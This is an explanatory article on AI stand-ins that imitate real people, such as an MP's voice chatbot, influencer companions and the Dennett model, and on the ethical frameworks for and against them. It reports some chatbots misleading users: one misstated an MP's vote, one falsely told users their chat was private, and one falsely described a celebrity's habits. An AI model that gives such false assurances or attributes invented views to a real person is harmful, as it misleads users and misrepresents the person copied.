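# AI stand-ins for real people: trust and harm when users know they are artificial

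## What a disclosed AI stand-in is and where people meet one

An AI stand-in is a computer system that uses the name, face, voice or manner of a real person and replies to people without that person composing each reply. Since 2023, influencers, sports stars, company executives and a British member of parliament have allowed such systems to imitate them. Many stand-ins are "disclosed", meaning that the operator tells users the stand-in is artificial.

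People disagree about how much disclosure achieves. Supporters argue that a stand-in is acceptable if the person copied has consented and users know what they are talking to, and some philosophers have developed this into five conditions. Critics reply that a familiar face or voice may still influence people who know it is artificial, and that a label leaves out much of what users would want to know.

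### A conversation with AI Mark

In August 2025 Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from Leeds, released a talking chatbot of himself, built by Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency. Min (2025) reported in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* that he wanted constituents to be able to reach him at any hour. Visitors to the website asked questions aloud and heard answers in a close copy of Sewards's voice. The Nightly quoted the chatbot's greeting, which began, "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley."

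In PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a reporter describes an hour with the chatbot on its launch day. When asked about the record of past Labour governments, the chatbot said that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had "significantly affected Labour's legacy" and had divided the party. The real Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. The chatbot also wrote a profile for the dating app Tinder at the reporter's request, including the line "Let's build a future together one date at a time", although Sewards has a wife and children.

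Someone listening to those answers could separately believe that the voice is artificial, that Sewards approved the chatbot, and that it says what Sewards would say. The third belief is about fidelity, which is how closely a stand-in's answers match the ones the real person would give.

Listeners could learn from the greeting only that the chatbot was artificial. Sewards had approved it, but a prankster could have written the same greeting, so listeners had to learn of his approval elsewhere. He had also approved only the system, in advance, and not the dating profile. After the conversation with PoliticsHome, he promised to "tighten" the system.

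Fidelity is harder to judge. The Iraq answer may well match what Sewards thinks, but listeners had no public statement to compare it with. They could check another answer against his voting record. According to the business magazine Raconteur, a reporter from the newspaper Metro asked about a cut to Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare payment, and the chatbot said Sewards had opposed it, but he had voted for it. A constituent who understood that the voice was artificial could still have come away with a false idea of how their MP voted.

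A stand-in can be obviously artificial even though the person it imitates never approved it. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This'*, reported that Muse, Meta's AI model, wrote sexual messages while playing real people. Anyone chatting with Muse knows it is an AI, but can't tell from that whether those people agreed.

### What counts as a stand-in

Philosophers who write about these systems often call them "digital duplicates" and define them as partial recreations of real people that are at least semi-autonomous. "Partial" means that the system copies only some of a person's attributes. AI Mark, for example, had Sewards's voice and a selection of his positions. "Semi-autonomous" means that it can act without the person directing each action. Several things that look like stand-ins don't meet every part of this definition.

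A person-driven avatar is a digital figure whose words and movements come live from the person it represents. In September 2026 Meta demonstrated a new kind, which it calls "holograms", and Pero tried two versions for *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain* (2026). One is for Meta's VR glasses, due in spring 2027. It uses a full-body phone scan to create the figure, and sensors in the glasses track the wearer so that the figure matches their expressions and gestures in real time. Pero talked to a Meta employee this way and found the image slightly low in resolution and less photorealistic than Meta advertises, but still felt almost as though someone were in the room. However lifelike the figure looks, the employee chooses its words, so there is little question of whether it speaks faithfully for them.

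The version for Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses is less clear-cut. These glasses cannot read the wearer's face, so Meta uses Muse to animate a copy of it during a video call. The wearer holds the conversation and the model makes up the facial expressions. In Pero's copy, the smile was not quite right and the eyes were too wide. An animated copy like this is not a stand-in, since only the wearer is replying, but the other caller sees expressions the wearer never made.

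Invented characters also fall outside the definition, because they don't stand in for a real person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI influencer*, describes AI influencers as computer-generated personas that collect followers and promote brands with no person behind them. Tilly Norwood, the "AI actor" in CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026), is another example. Platforms have begun to press for labels on such figures. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, reported that the penalty for leaving the label off is demotion, and GadgetBond's *Instagram renames AI creator tag to AI-generated profile* (2026) reported that the label got a plainer name at about the same time. A notice that an invented figure is artificial tells followers most of what they need to know, because there is no original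 whose approval or opinions they could be wrong about.

A deepfake is AI-generated or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Unlike users of a disclosed stand-in, viewers of an undisclosed deepfake do not know that the figure is artificial. The BBC mentions a Hong Kong case in which fraudsters reportedly used an AI clone in a video meeting to trick staff, causing a $25 million loss.

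Some AI copies are made with the person's full consent but are not stand-ins, because they don't converse. In WN Hub's *A football commentator has granted EA permission to utilize an AI-generated version* (2026), Guy Mowbray explains that he used to record each player's name about five ways for Electronic Arts' football games. He has now let the company clone his voice to help with a list of more than 20,000 players. The clone reads out the names and doesn't respond to anyone.

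### How companies build one

A typical stand-in starts from a general language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of its input. AI Mark ran on GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, according to Sewards in *What 'AI Mark' taught me about the realities of the new technology*. Such a model can already write fluently about the Iraq war, the Labour Party and dating profiles before anyone adds information about the person.

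The builder then supplies material from the person. Executives upload their writings, speeches, interviews and even meetings to start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus. Sewards supplied his stances, his speeches and his usual solutions to constituents' problems. The builder can write this material into a prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. Another method is retrieval, in which software searches the person's documents for passages that resemble the user's question and passes them to the model with the question. The builder can also train the model further on the person's writing, which adjusts the model's internal numbers. This can capture a manner of speaking, but it leaves no particular passage to check an answer against.

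Many unapproved statements probably get in at this stage, because nobody's papers cover every question. When a user asks about something the material leaves out, the general model still produces a fluent reply in the first person. Sewards told PoliticsHome that the Iraq answer drew on his policy positions and other responses he had supplied. If so, the model extrapolated from views he had given to one he had not. The cause of the Universal Credit mistake is less clear. The vote was public record, so either the material lacked it or the model got the answer wrong despite having it. Restricting a model to one person's work may reduce such errors without eliminating them. The material may also not be the person's own. Meta's terms for creators' chatbots on Instagram, for example, allow the system to draw on other websites.

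Sewards found no good setting for the guardrails, his term for rules about what the system may discuss. Under loose rules, AI Mark had useful conversations but also wrote dating profiles on request. After thousands of conversations, he tightened the rules until AI Mark responded only to key phrases, which he said made it hard to tell from an ordinary chatbot. He also read every transcript, which could catch an error only after a constituent had heard it, and the project saved him no time.

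The company that runs a stand-in can have its own interest in what the stand-in says. In 2023 Meta offered a character called Coco with the face of Charli D'Amelio, who became famous on TikTok and had more than 151 million followers there. When an investor asked Coco for help with a viral TikTok, the reply began "Ummm, i dont do tiktok". Fortune (2023) asked Meta whether it had a policy against mentioning competitors, and a spokesperson did not know. The reply may have been an accident, but fans still saw D'Amelio's face attached to a statement that was plainly false of her.

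Last, the builder adds a voice and sometimes a face. Sewards spent about two hours recording answers to questions so that the software could pick up his emotional and vocal range. The recording session also shaped how the stand-in came across. He later thought he had sounded too posh and too direct, and some users found AI Mark angry when it could not answer a question. The parts often come from different suppliers. BNN Bloomberg (2023) showed the television anchor Tom Mackenzie talking to a double of himself, for which ChatGPT wrote the replies and the London company Synthesia supplied the animated likeness. A voice synthesiser reads out whatever text it receives, so an invented opinion sounds just as much like the person as a real one.

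### From creators' chatbots to game characters

Many of these problems were already visible in 2023 with CarynAI, a voice chatbot of Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old influencer in Arizona. She and the start-up Forever Voices began offering it to fans that May for a dollar a minute. The Los Angeles Times (2023) described it as an explicitly romantic companion that promised to "cure loneliness". Marjorie had approved the chatbot but lost control of it. The Conversation reports that she sold the rights to another start-up, BanterAI, after Forever Voices' chief executive was arrested, while Forever Voices kept running its own version. She closed the BanterAI version in early 2024.

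In September 2023, Meta launched nearly 30 AI characters on Instagram, including some with the faces of Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner but not their names. A note at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI," according to TechRadar's *I've been getting life advice from 'Snoop Dogg' AI on Instagram*. Meta dropped the characters in late July 2024. At about the same time, it opened AI Studio in the United States, a tool that let creators make "an AI as an extension of themselves" to answer fans' messages, as the South African technology magazine Stuff (2024) reported. The chatbots ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

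One of the first belonged to the podcast host Violetta Elaia Benson. Fast Company Middle East's *Instagram owned real friendships. Its new AI chatbots encourage fake ones* reports that, when messaged, the chatbot said Benson loves the Korean drama *Crash Landing on You* and that her father taught her chess when she was five. Meta built the system and let creators give it facts, links and topics to avoid. Instagram warned that Benson could read the thread at any time and that "Some messages generated by AI may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Unlike AI Mark's greeting, this label covers accuracy as well as artificiality. But it applies equally to every message, so a fan cannot tell whether Benson supplied the chess story or the model made it up.

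At work, the people copied are often the bosses. Dara Ladjevardian, who runs Delphi, approved a chatbot of himself that his company built, and he linked to it in his email signature under the name "digital mind". Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reports that the chatbot, when asked whether Ladjevardian could see the chat, answered that the conversation was private. Ladjevardian himself said that he could read the chats and that the answer was "probably" a bug. In *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*, Kwek met another kind of double, a life-sized talking projection of David Nussbaum, founder of the hologram company Proto, with Nussbaum himself standing beside it.

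In games, characters that hold unscripted conversations are now fairly easy to make. Palumbo's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* traces Epic Games' current tool back to an AI Darth Vader in its game Fortnite, over which the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge. Epic released the tool in April 2026 for people who build their own worlds inside the game. A Google Gemini model processes the player's speech and writes the reply, and ElevenLabs software voices it (Epic Games, 2026). Builders could publish worlds with such characters from 30 July 2026. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced fixed voices and personalities for 36 Fortnite characters. Epic developed the voice models from the performances of actors who had agreed to this. Although each voice comes from a real performer, the player meets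 a fictional character, so these are not stand-ins for the actors by the definition above. The watermark that Epic described in April marks a project as unpublished and does not identify the actor.

The avatar company Genies and MLB Players Inc., the business arm of the baseball players' union, have made 3D companions of real players, which Trend Hunter describes as AI companions that remember past conversations with a fan. They were approved through a group licence of the kind that covers trading cards. Employment Hero cites the Toronto lawyer Dave Stern, who thinks that separate deals with every athlete would be impractical for cards and video games, but that some players may want to be "meaningfully consulted" about an avatar that talks. Even though the licence is genuine, a fan may be wrong to assume that a particular player reviewed and approved his companion. Private people can also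 become AI characters. In *We're Not Making Twins*, Cizek writes about *Block Party*, an unfinished game whose makers are filling a virtual Brooklyn with AI characters in the likeness of their real neighbours.

### Whom a stand-in can harm

A chatbot can give users false information, as in the Universal Credit case, or lead them to confide something by wrongly assuring them that nobody else will read it. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab told Kwek that AI clones can influence how people think and decide, and that they "can wear the identity of someone we already know and trust". If he is right, users may trust a stand-in because they trust the real person.

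The person copied can find their voice attached to opinions they never expressed, and can lose control of a copy they once approved, as Marjorie did.

Third parties never chose to talk to the stand-in or to be part of it. Some are people it talks about. AI Mark wrote a haiku that called Nigel Farage, the leader of the rival Reform party, a "Brexit firebrand", and the dating profile it wrote for Sewards might have been unwelcome to his wife. Performers whose work a synthetic voice could replace also have a stake, which is why an actors' union took an interest in the synthetic Darth Vader voice.

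## The case for allowing stand-ins with consent and disclosure

The simplest argument for allowing stand-ins is that consent and disclosure leave the people who could object with little to complain about. The person copied has agreed to the use of their face or voice, and users know they are dealing with a machine. Anna Strasser, a philosopher who helped to build a language model of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, made the point about consent in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, saying that building a replica of somebody "without asking" would be ethically wrong.

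Consent and disclosure still leave gaps. Caryn Marjorie agreed to CarynAI and then lost control of it, and AI Mark wrote a haiku about Nigel Farage without his consent. In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a fuller version of the argument that adds three conditions to consent and disclosure. They were partly answering Dennett, who by then wanted to outlaw AI imitations of people altogether. They looked for conditions strict enough that most people, whatever their moral outlook, could accept a stand-in that met them, rather than defending a permissive moral theory. Danaher introduced the proposal on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2024), and warned that the risks of such copies are significant and hard to mitigate.

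### What there is to gain, and who gains it

Most of the benefits that Danaher and Nyholm list come from the idea that more of a person's valuable work would be better, but one person can only do so much. A professor cannot tutor every student at any hour, and a therapist cannot always be on call. A stand-in could do a version of either job. Danaher and Nyholm see the same motive behind CarynAI and the chatbot of Kaitlyn "Amouranth" Siragusa, another social media star, though they add that income no doubt mattered too.

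The moral philosopher Peter Singer has a public chatbot of this kind. In a blog post for BMJ, its developer described collecting Singer's writings, choosing priority topics and testing prototypes with Singer and colleagues. Singer apparently thought the result good enough to release, so people who would never get to talk to him could question an imitation of him.

The person copied gets only part of the benefit. Danaher and Nyholm separate what people gain from having a relationship, such as income or business contacts, from what they gain by living through it. A stand-in can earn money for the person while they sleep, but the person doesn't get to enjoy the jokes in conversations they weren't part of. Users do take part in the conversation, so they get whatever it offers directly. Philosophers disagree about how much that is, and some think a relationship with an artificial partner is always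 inferior to one with a human.

A stand-in that takes over dull or unpleasant work brings relief only because the person copied does not have to experience it. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who built a lifelike robot of himself, jokes that he could send it to give his talks. The person copied could use the time saved to do more work or go home early, but supervising the stand-in takes up some of that time, and in Mark Sewards's case it took up all of it.

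Danaher and Nyholm also mention that after someone dies, a stand-in could comfort relatives or finish a book the person had left incomplete. Stand-ins could also help people make decisions. A doctor at the end of a long shift could consult a model of their own best judgement, which would help the patient as much as the doctor.

Danaher and Nyholm do not estimate how likely or how large any of these possibilities is. They note that the studies in which AI made workers more productive mostly tested general systems, not copies of particular people. In a companion paper, *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, they also consider whether wider access could backfire. Many ethicists think that a life is valuable partly because it is scarce, so copying someone might make them less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm find this worry plausible but open to dispute, because scarcity can equally be seen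 as a tragedy that limits what a person is worth to others. Copies might also make the real person more sought after. For example, fans might pay extra to hear a singer in person once copies were everywhere.

### Five conditions

Danaher and Nyholm call their proposal a "minimally viable permissibility principle", by analogy with the bare-bones product that a company launches first. Creating and using a stand-in is permissible, they argue, in any context where all of the following hold:

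- The person copied gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It has at least some positive value.
- The people who interact with it know that it is a digital duplicate.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce its risks.
- Nothing about the context calls for the real person to be there.

They propose that a stand-in meeting all five conditions is permissible. They do not claim that each condition is necessary, so a stand-in that misses one may still be permissible for some other reason. Jonathan Swift cannot consent to a chatbot of himself, for instance, but they see no strong objection to making one so long after his death. They suggest a waiting period of roughly 70 years, like the one in copyright law. A stand-in that meets all five conditions can still be a bad idea, since a person may be entitled to release a chatbot of themselves that is dull and damages their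 career.

Danaher and Nyholm also allow a looser reading, in which a stand-in is more clearly permissible the more fully it meets the conditions, and more impermissible the further it falls short. Sufficient conditions alone can't support this, because on the strict reading, failing to meet one doesn't show whether a stand-in is permissible. The looser reading is probably more useful in practice, because few commercial stand-ins will meet every condition.

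**Consent.** A person's face, voice and ways of thinking are part of who they are, and under most moral theories, people should have some control over these. Requiring consent also guards against identity theft. Danaher and Nyholm argue that the person must know who is copying them and why, and must have the chance to try the stand-in and veto it before the public uses it. The person can withdraw at any time, and the operator must ask again before changing the stand-in's form or use. Danaher and Nyholm admit that people will argue over what counts as a new use. They worry more that people will consent to stand-ins the way they accept software licenses, without reading the terms.

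Supporters of this position would require consent even for private use. An employee may throw darts at a picture of the boss at home without the boss's consent, but an AI copy of the boss takes far more personal data to make and may not stay private.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh, who apply the five conditions to Holocaust testimony in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), ask whether it might be impossible to truly consent to a digital duplicate, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery. Danaher and Nyholm's best reply is probably the right to withdraw. A contract of slavery is objectionable largely because it gives away the freedom to leave, and someone who can shut down their stand-in keeps that freedom, provided the shutdown works.

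The positive value condition is deliberately easy to meet. Someone who makes a copy of themselves to chat with at night, purely for amusement, meets it. But the value has to be one that other people could endorse, so a fraudster's profits from a stolen identity don't count. The condition mainly excludes stand-ins meant to torment or manipulate somebody.

Danaher and Nyholm require transparency towards the people who interact with a stand-in, whom they call "third parties". Users who mistake a copy for the original may trust it too far or grow too attached to it. A patient who hears from an AI copy of their doctor that they have cancer will probably take the news more seriously if they think the doctor is speaking. Someone who trusts AI more than doctors also needs to know which one is speaking, so they can judge when to rely on it. Danaher and Nyholm would rather remind users too often than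 too rarely, at least until people learn where to expect stand-ins. They would also protect copied people who might lose track of which one is the copy, such as those with dementia.

**Risk mitigation.** This condition is easy to accept in the abstract, since almost everyone agrees that people should prevent harm where they can. Danaher and Nyholm deliberately leave "appropriate" mitigation vague. They point to risk matrices, tables that rank dangers by probability and seriousness. Identity theft would rank high, but a general decline in the value of individuality would be hard to place. By default, the burden of mitigation falls on whoever has most control over the stand-in's effects, often the company that runs it. An employer who wants copies of its staff might have to pay for the safeguards.

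This vagueness helps make the principle widely acceptable, but it also shifts disagreement to how the conditions should be applied. Two people could accept all five conditions and still reach opposite verdicts on a romantic chatbot, because one demands more protection for lonely fans than the other.

Some occasions call for the person, not a proxy. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a busy spouse who sends a stand-in to chat with their partner every evening. The partner would have someone to talk to, but such conversations matter largely because the spouse is the one listening. Danaher and Nyholm accept that cultures differ on where presence matters and that opinions change. Many people would find it disrespectful to pay strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral, yet the practice showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan.

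### The model of Daniel Dennett

Danaher and Nyholm test their principle on the Dennett model, nicknamed DigiDan. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe how they built the early versions in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* Dennett gave them a folder of his work, and for a pilot they further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 13 of his books and 185 of his articles, nearly two million words. In the later experiment, published as *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), the researchers asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions to test whether readers could tell their answers apart.

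The project handled consent well. Dennett agreed to it, supplied the material and answered the test questions himself. According to Vice, the researchers also promised not to publish any of the model's text without his approval. This gave Dennett a say over particular sentences, whereas Sewards had only approved a system in advance. Strasser and colleagues printed sample answers with Dennett's permission, and warned readers that some were vague and that one was arguably wrong about his views.

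The Dennett experiment had clear benefits. It helped to show that a model could produce text hard to distinguish from a leading philosopher's. Strasser and colleagues also found that playing with the model sometimes reminded them of relevant passages in Dennett's work that they had not thought of.

The experiment was transparent in that readers knew they were choosing between Dennett's answers and a machine's, even though it depended on their not knowing which were which. The researchers did not pass off the machine's answers as his.

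The researchers reduced the risks mainly by not letting outsiders question the model directly. Strasser and colleagues had warned that people might mistake its output for Dennett's own opinions, and that it could attribute other philosophers' views to him because his books discuss so many of them. They thought responsible use would require expert knowledge of the author. Nobody who read a research paper or attended a talk about the model was entitled to Dennett's real presence.

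Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the model was permissible, as far as they can tell. They think making it was probably also a good idea, but they treat that as a separate question that their principle cannot settle. Dennett may have come to disagree. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, Danaher suggests that experience with DigiDan may partly explain why Dennett called for a ban in May 2023.

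The model shows that a stand-in can meet all five conditions. But it is an easy case, because a few researchers worked with one willing expert on AI and had no paying customers. A company that runs a commercial chatbot cannot reduce the risks by keeping the public out.

### A creator's paid chatbot

CarynAI, Marjorie's paid romantic chatbot, is a less clear case. She had agreed to it and was promoting it at launch, which looks like consent, although whether that consent was fully informed depends on how well she understood what the chatbot might say to fans. She later sold the rights to a second company, but the first kept its own version running. Consent to one company's chatbot does not carry over to another's, and Danaher and Nyholm require consent to last as long as the stand-in does. The first company's version therefore fails the condition, even though the same product probably met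 it a few months earlier.

CarynAI meets the low standard for positive value, since Marjorie earned money and fans got conversations they were willing to pay for. Their willingness to pay is no evidence for the much bigger claim that the chatbot would "cure loneliness." If it had mainly exploited lonely people, its income would not count as value, just as a fraudster's does not.

The chatbot meets the transparency condition, at least narrowly. Its name contained the letters "AI", and fans knew they were not speaking to Marjorie. They were less likely to know that two companies were running versions of her at once, and that only one had bought the rights from her. Danaher and Nyholm require only that users know they are dealing with a duplicate, so an operator could meet this condition without telling fans whether the person copied still approved.

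Consent does not always let people stop their AI stand-ins. Marjorie was able to shut down the second company's version, but her approval had not given her the power to stop the first company's.

It is unclear whether the chatbot broke the condition about real presence. Intimate relationships are Danaher and Nyholm's standard example of where a proxy is inadequate, and CarynAI was explicitly romantic, but Marjorie was not neglecting a partner by sending a machine in her place. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* distinguishes task-specific duplicates, which do a single job such as drafting academic prose in someone's style, from relational duplicates, which recreate a person within a particular relationship from material such as private messages and letters. CarynAI offered the intimacy of a relational duplicate to people who had no such relationship with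 Marjorie to recreate. Fans could hardly claim that she owed them her presence, but some might still have paid in the hope of something like it.

Read strictly, the principle does not settle whether CarynAI is permissible, because CarynAI fails at least one of the conditions and the conditions are not necessary. If permissibility is a matter of degree, CarynAI was more permissible at launch than after the sale. An approval given at launch can therefore go out of date even if the chatbot's manner, voice and label stay the same.

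### Why a copy is hard to recall

Danaher and Nyholm suspect that mitigation is the hardest condition to satisfy and the biggest obstacle to permissible stand-ins. They ask readers to imagine a biological copy of a person, which could cause many of the same harms but would be in one place at a time, and in an extreme case the authorities could lock it up. Digital files, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to destroy. Once music became digital, record companies found it virtually impossible to stop people from sharing it. Danaher and Nyholm mention cybersecurity, software lockdowns and "kill" switches as possible remedies, but say they are not qualified to judge whether these would be enough.

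The comparison with music fits some stand-ins better than others. Fans who chat with a stand-in on a company's server receive its replies, not the underlying model, so they cannot share it as they could a song. They can record its voice, though, and the recording may be enough for someone else to make a clone. In Marjorie's case, the company that had built the chatbot with her permission kept running it, so no piracy was involved.

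Withdrawal is therefore partly a question of contracts and law. In *Digital Doppelgangers*, Methuku and Myakala (2025) ask whether a host may keep versions derived from a clone after the person decides to delete it. They note that European data protection law lets people request erasure of their personal data but may not fully cover a clone already in wide use. In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, published by Tech Policy Press, Fenwick and Jurcys treat the five conditions as a baseline to which governments should add enforceable legal rights and personal control over data.

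If the right to withdraw is what separates agreeing to a stand-in from permanently giving up control of one's identity, then a copy that nobody can recall weakens the consent as well as the safeguards. A supporter of the principle could reply that people often give irrevocable permissions, for example by publishing a memoir. But a memoir does not keep producing new sentences in its author's name, and an abandoned stand-in might.

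### Towards a consensus

Nyholm has since joined a larger group looking for common ground. *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025) presented a framework developed through a meeting of experts in Singapore that September, and its subtitle referred to "an International Ethical Consensus". BMJ published the final version, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), in July, with the subtitle changed to "towards an international consensus".

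The 23 authors agree with Danaher and Nyholm on many points. They think stand-ins could be valuable in education, advocacy, medicine and grief, and want to govern the technology rather than prohibit it. Their framework includes transparency, authenticity and permission to use a person's information, which roughly match three of the five conditions.

Danaher and Nyholm offer one test for any context, which puts consent and harm on the same level. Hurshman and colleagues instead propose a two-tier framework, with harm and proportionality at the base and the other considerations as supporting values whose weight can vary between fields such as medicine and entertainment. They describe duplicates as tools for specific contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. For CarynAI, their framework would put less emphasis on whether Marjorie had agreed and more on how the chatbot was affecting her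 and her fans. Its verdicts would be less predictable, since people who weigh the values differently can disagree about the same stand-in.

Their list also includes "appropriate access", which has no direct counterpart among the five conditions. It might belong there, because restricting who could use the Dennett model did so much to keep it safe.

Members of the group have taken different positions in their other work. Kozlovski has asked whether anyone can truly consent to a duplicate, while Nyholm's principle assumes that people can. Jurcys wants legal rights in addition to ethical conditions. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski argue in *I Contain Multitudes* that people need several designs of duplicate for different purposes, which fits the group's attention to context better than it fits a single test.

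The group also includes people who have made stand-ins. Eric Schwitzgebel worked on the Dennett model, and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu have built models that write academic prose in their own styles. They know the technology firsthand, but their agreement is weaker evidence that opponents of stand-ins could accept the same terms.

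## The case that consent and a label are not enough

Critics of AI imitations of real people have objections that may still apply when users have read a clear label and the person copied has agreed to everything. The most common worry is that an imitation will fool somebody. Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, argued that chatbots that are not disclosed as AI threaten users' autonomy, because users cannot tell whether they are talking to a human. A clear label deals with that worry, and Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions require one.

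### Dennett's counterfeit people

In a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic, Daniel Dennett compared AI imitations of people to forged banknotes. He wrote that forgery is a very serious crime because it undermines the trust society depends on. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. The term covers invented characters as well as copies of real individuals.

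The essay is short and packs in many claims. Danaher, who disagrees with it, has reconstructed its main argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. People tend to trust anything that talks and behaves like a person.
2. Counterfeit people exploit this tendency, so whoever controls them gains trust without earning it.
3. Powerful companies and governments can use that trust to capture people's attention and talk them into opinions that leave them open to more manipulation.
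4. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and people manipulated in this way cannot give it.
5. Anything that puts democracy and freedom at such risk should be illegal.

Dennett concluded that making counterfeit people should be illegal.

The claim about trust draws on Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* objected that if it is useful to treat an imitation as if it were real, Dennett has little principled ground for opposing the imitation. Danaher defends Dennett, arguing that something could have beliefs in this sense without being a person, and that a company with an army of imitations would be dangerous even if they were persons.

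Dennett's ban does not seem to cover labelled stand-ins. The word "counterfeit" suggests as much, since laws against counterfeiting do not ban toy money. He also wanted AI imitations to carry digital watermarks, and Daily Nous quotes his call for "horrific penalties" for people who disable a watermark or pass along technology without one. Those penalties would make little sense if watermarked imitations were also illegal. As a proposal for a law, the essay comes close to Danaher and Nyholm's transparency condition with criminal penalties attached.

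Four years before his proposal, Dennett (2019) wrote in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* that the urge to attribute humanlike thought to machines is "almost overpoweringly strong". He expected even expert users to "befriend" their tools now and then. He also thought people would dislike learning to resist the urge, because someone who practises treating an apparent person as a thing is acquiring "an ugly talent". If he is right, a label tells users what they are dealing with but does not stop them from trusting it, so most of the argument for a ban also applies to labelled stand-ins.

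His evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. He mentions the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to work out whether they were chatting with a human or a program, and says that simple tricks easily fooled very intelligent people. But those judges did not know which they were talking to, so we can learn little from their mistakes about people who have been told. His other example is ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users felt they were having a heart-to-heart conversation. This is more relevant, but it is an anecdote.

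In the 2019 essay Dennett also asked for more than a notice that a system is artificial. He wanted operators to hold licences and manufacturers to publish the kinds of question that a system cannot responsibly answer, much as drug advertisements list side effects. By that standard, AI Mark's greeting would have had to warn constituents that it could not responsibly answer questions about Mark Sewards's voting record.

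### What the word "twin" promises

Some labels identify a product as software while suggesting that it is, in some sense, the same as the person it imitates. Dara Ladjevardian of Delphi calls his chatbot a "digital mind", Meta told creators that they could make "an AI as an extension of themselves", and other companies sell "digital twins".

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that calling a system somebody's twin implies that the two are strongly similar. They say that current systems lack this similarity on any plausible understanding of it, and that people will rely on it anyway, so the name misleads even users who know they are talking to a machine.

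The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a model of a physical object, kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car's dashboard counts as one, but a static 3D model of the car does not, however precise it is. A chatbot built once from somebody's old speeches is not a digital twin either, because it does not change when the person changes their mind.

Annoni and colleagues ask for "strong similarity" rather than perfect likeness, since human twins also differ from each other. They offer three interpretations of what has to be similar.

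On the behaviourist reading, only the answers matter. A system is a person's twin if it gives answers that the person could plausibly have given, in both style and content. Ideally, the person would be willing to endorse the answers. If the person has died, people who know their work well could try to tell the real answers from the system's. Annoni and colleagues say that the model of Dennett failed this test, because Dennett experts and readers of a philosophy blog could distinguish its answers from his. Danaher and Nyholm cite the same experiment to show how hard the answers were to tell apart. The two descriptions are compatible, because the experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook the model's answers for Dennett's.

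The test also has a flaw, because picking out Dennett's own answer is a different task from judging whether an answer is faithful to his views. Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped build the model, writes in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that on one question it arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did. A reader who looked for the answer closest to Dennett's published views could have picked the model's and been marked wrong.

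Annoni and colleagues also give general reasons to expect a copy's answers to differ from the person's. The material about a person always has gaps, and models can make false statements even when they have the correct information, so we should expect errors like AI Mark's. People also change, so it is unclear which version of a person the copy should match. Some of these problems mislead users more than others. A model that answers "I don't know" is a less complete copy but doesn't mislead users, and an operator could deal with change by putting a date on the copy.

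The representational reading also requires that the system have access to the knowledge, memories and experiences behind the person's answers, and that it behave as one coherent character at work, with friends and at home. Its answers should also be right for the right reasons. A copy of the philosopher Derek Parfit might correctly guess that he enjoyed photography, but only because many similar people did, when the real explanation was, say, a series of trips to Venice. Annoni and colleagues think that current systems fall far short. Recorded data covers a tiny part of a life, transcripts lose tone and gesture, and people behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Models are also hard to keep consistent between settings, so developers combine separate versions for separate tasks to look like a single agent.

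The phenomenal reading requires a twin to have experiences that resemble those of the person it copies. Annoni and colleagues hold that language models are almost certainly not conscious. They compare a model to an actor, who can mimic a character without being that character.

The case against current systems is strongest on the readings that matter least to most users. A constituent who asks AI Mark about welfare payments needs it to state Sewards's position correctly, not to share his memories or feelings. The paper's main evidence on whether current systems can do this is a single experiment with a version of GPT-3, a model several generations old by 2026, and Annoni and colleagues deliberately avoid assessing any particular product. Their point about gaps in the material doesn't depend on the model's age, but it would also apply to a human assistant who answers letters for an MP.

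Critics of the term "digital twin" disagree about which way it misleads. According to Annoni and colleagues, Cristina Voinea and two co-authors reject it because it understates the connection between the system and the person, since a twin is a different person who happens to be similar, whereas these systems simulate one specific individual. Voinea and her co-authors prefer "AI SIM", short for "AI Simulated Mind", but Annoni and colleagues think this name also promises too much.

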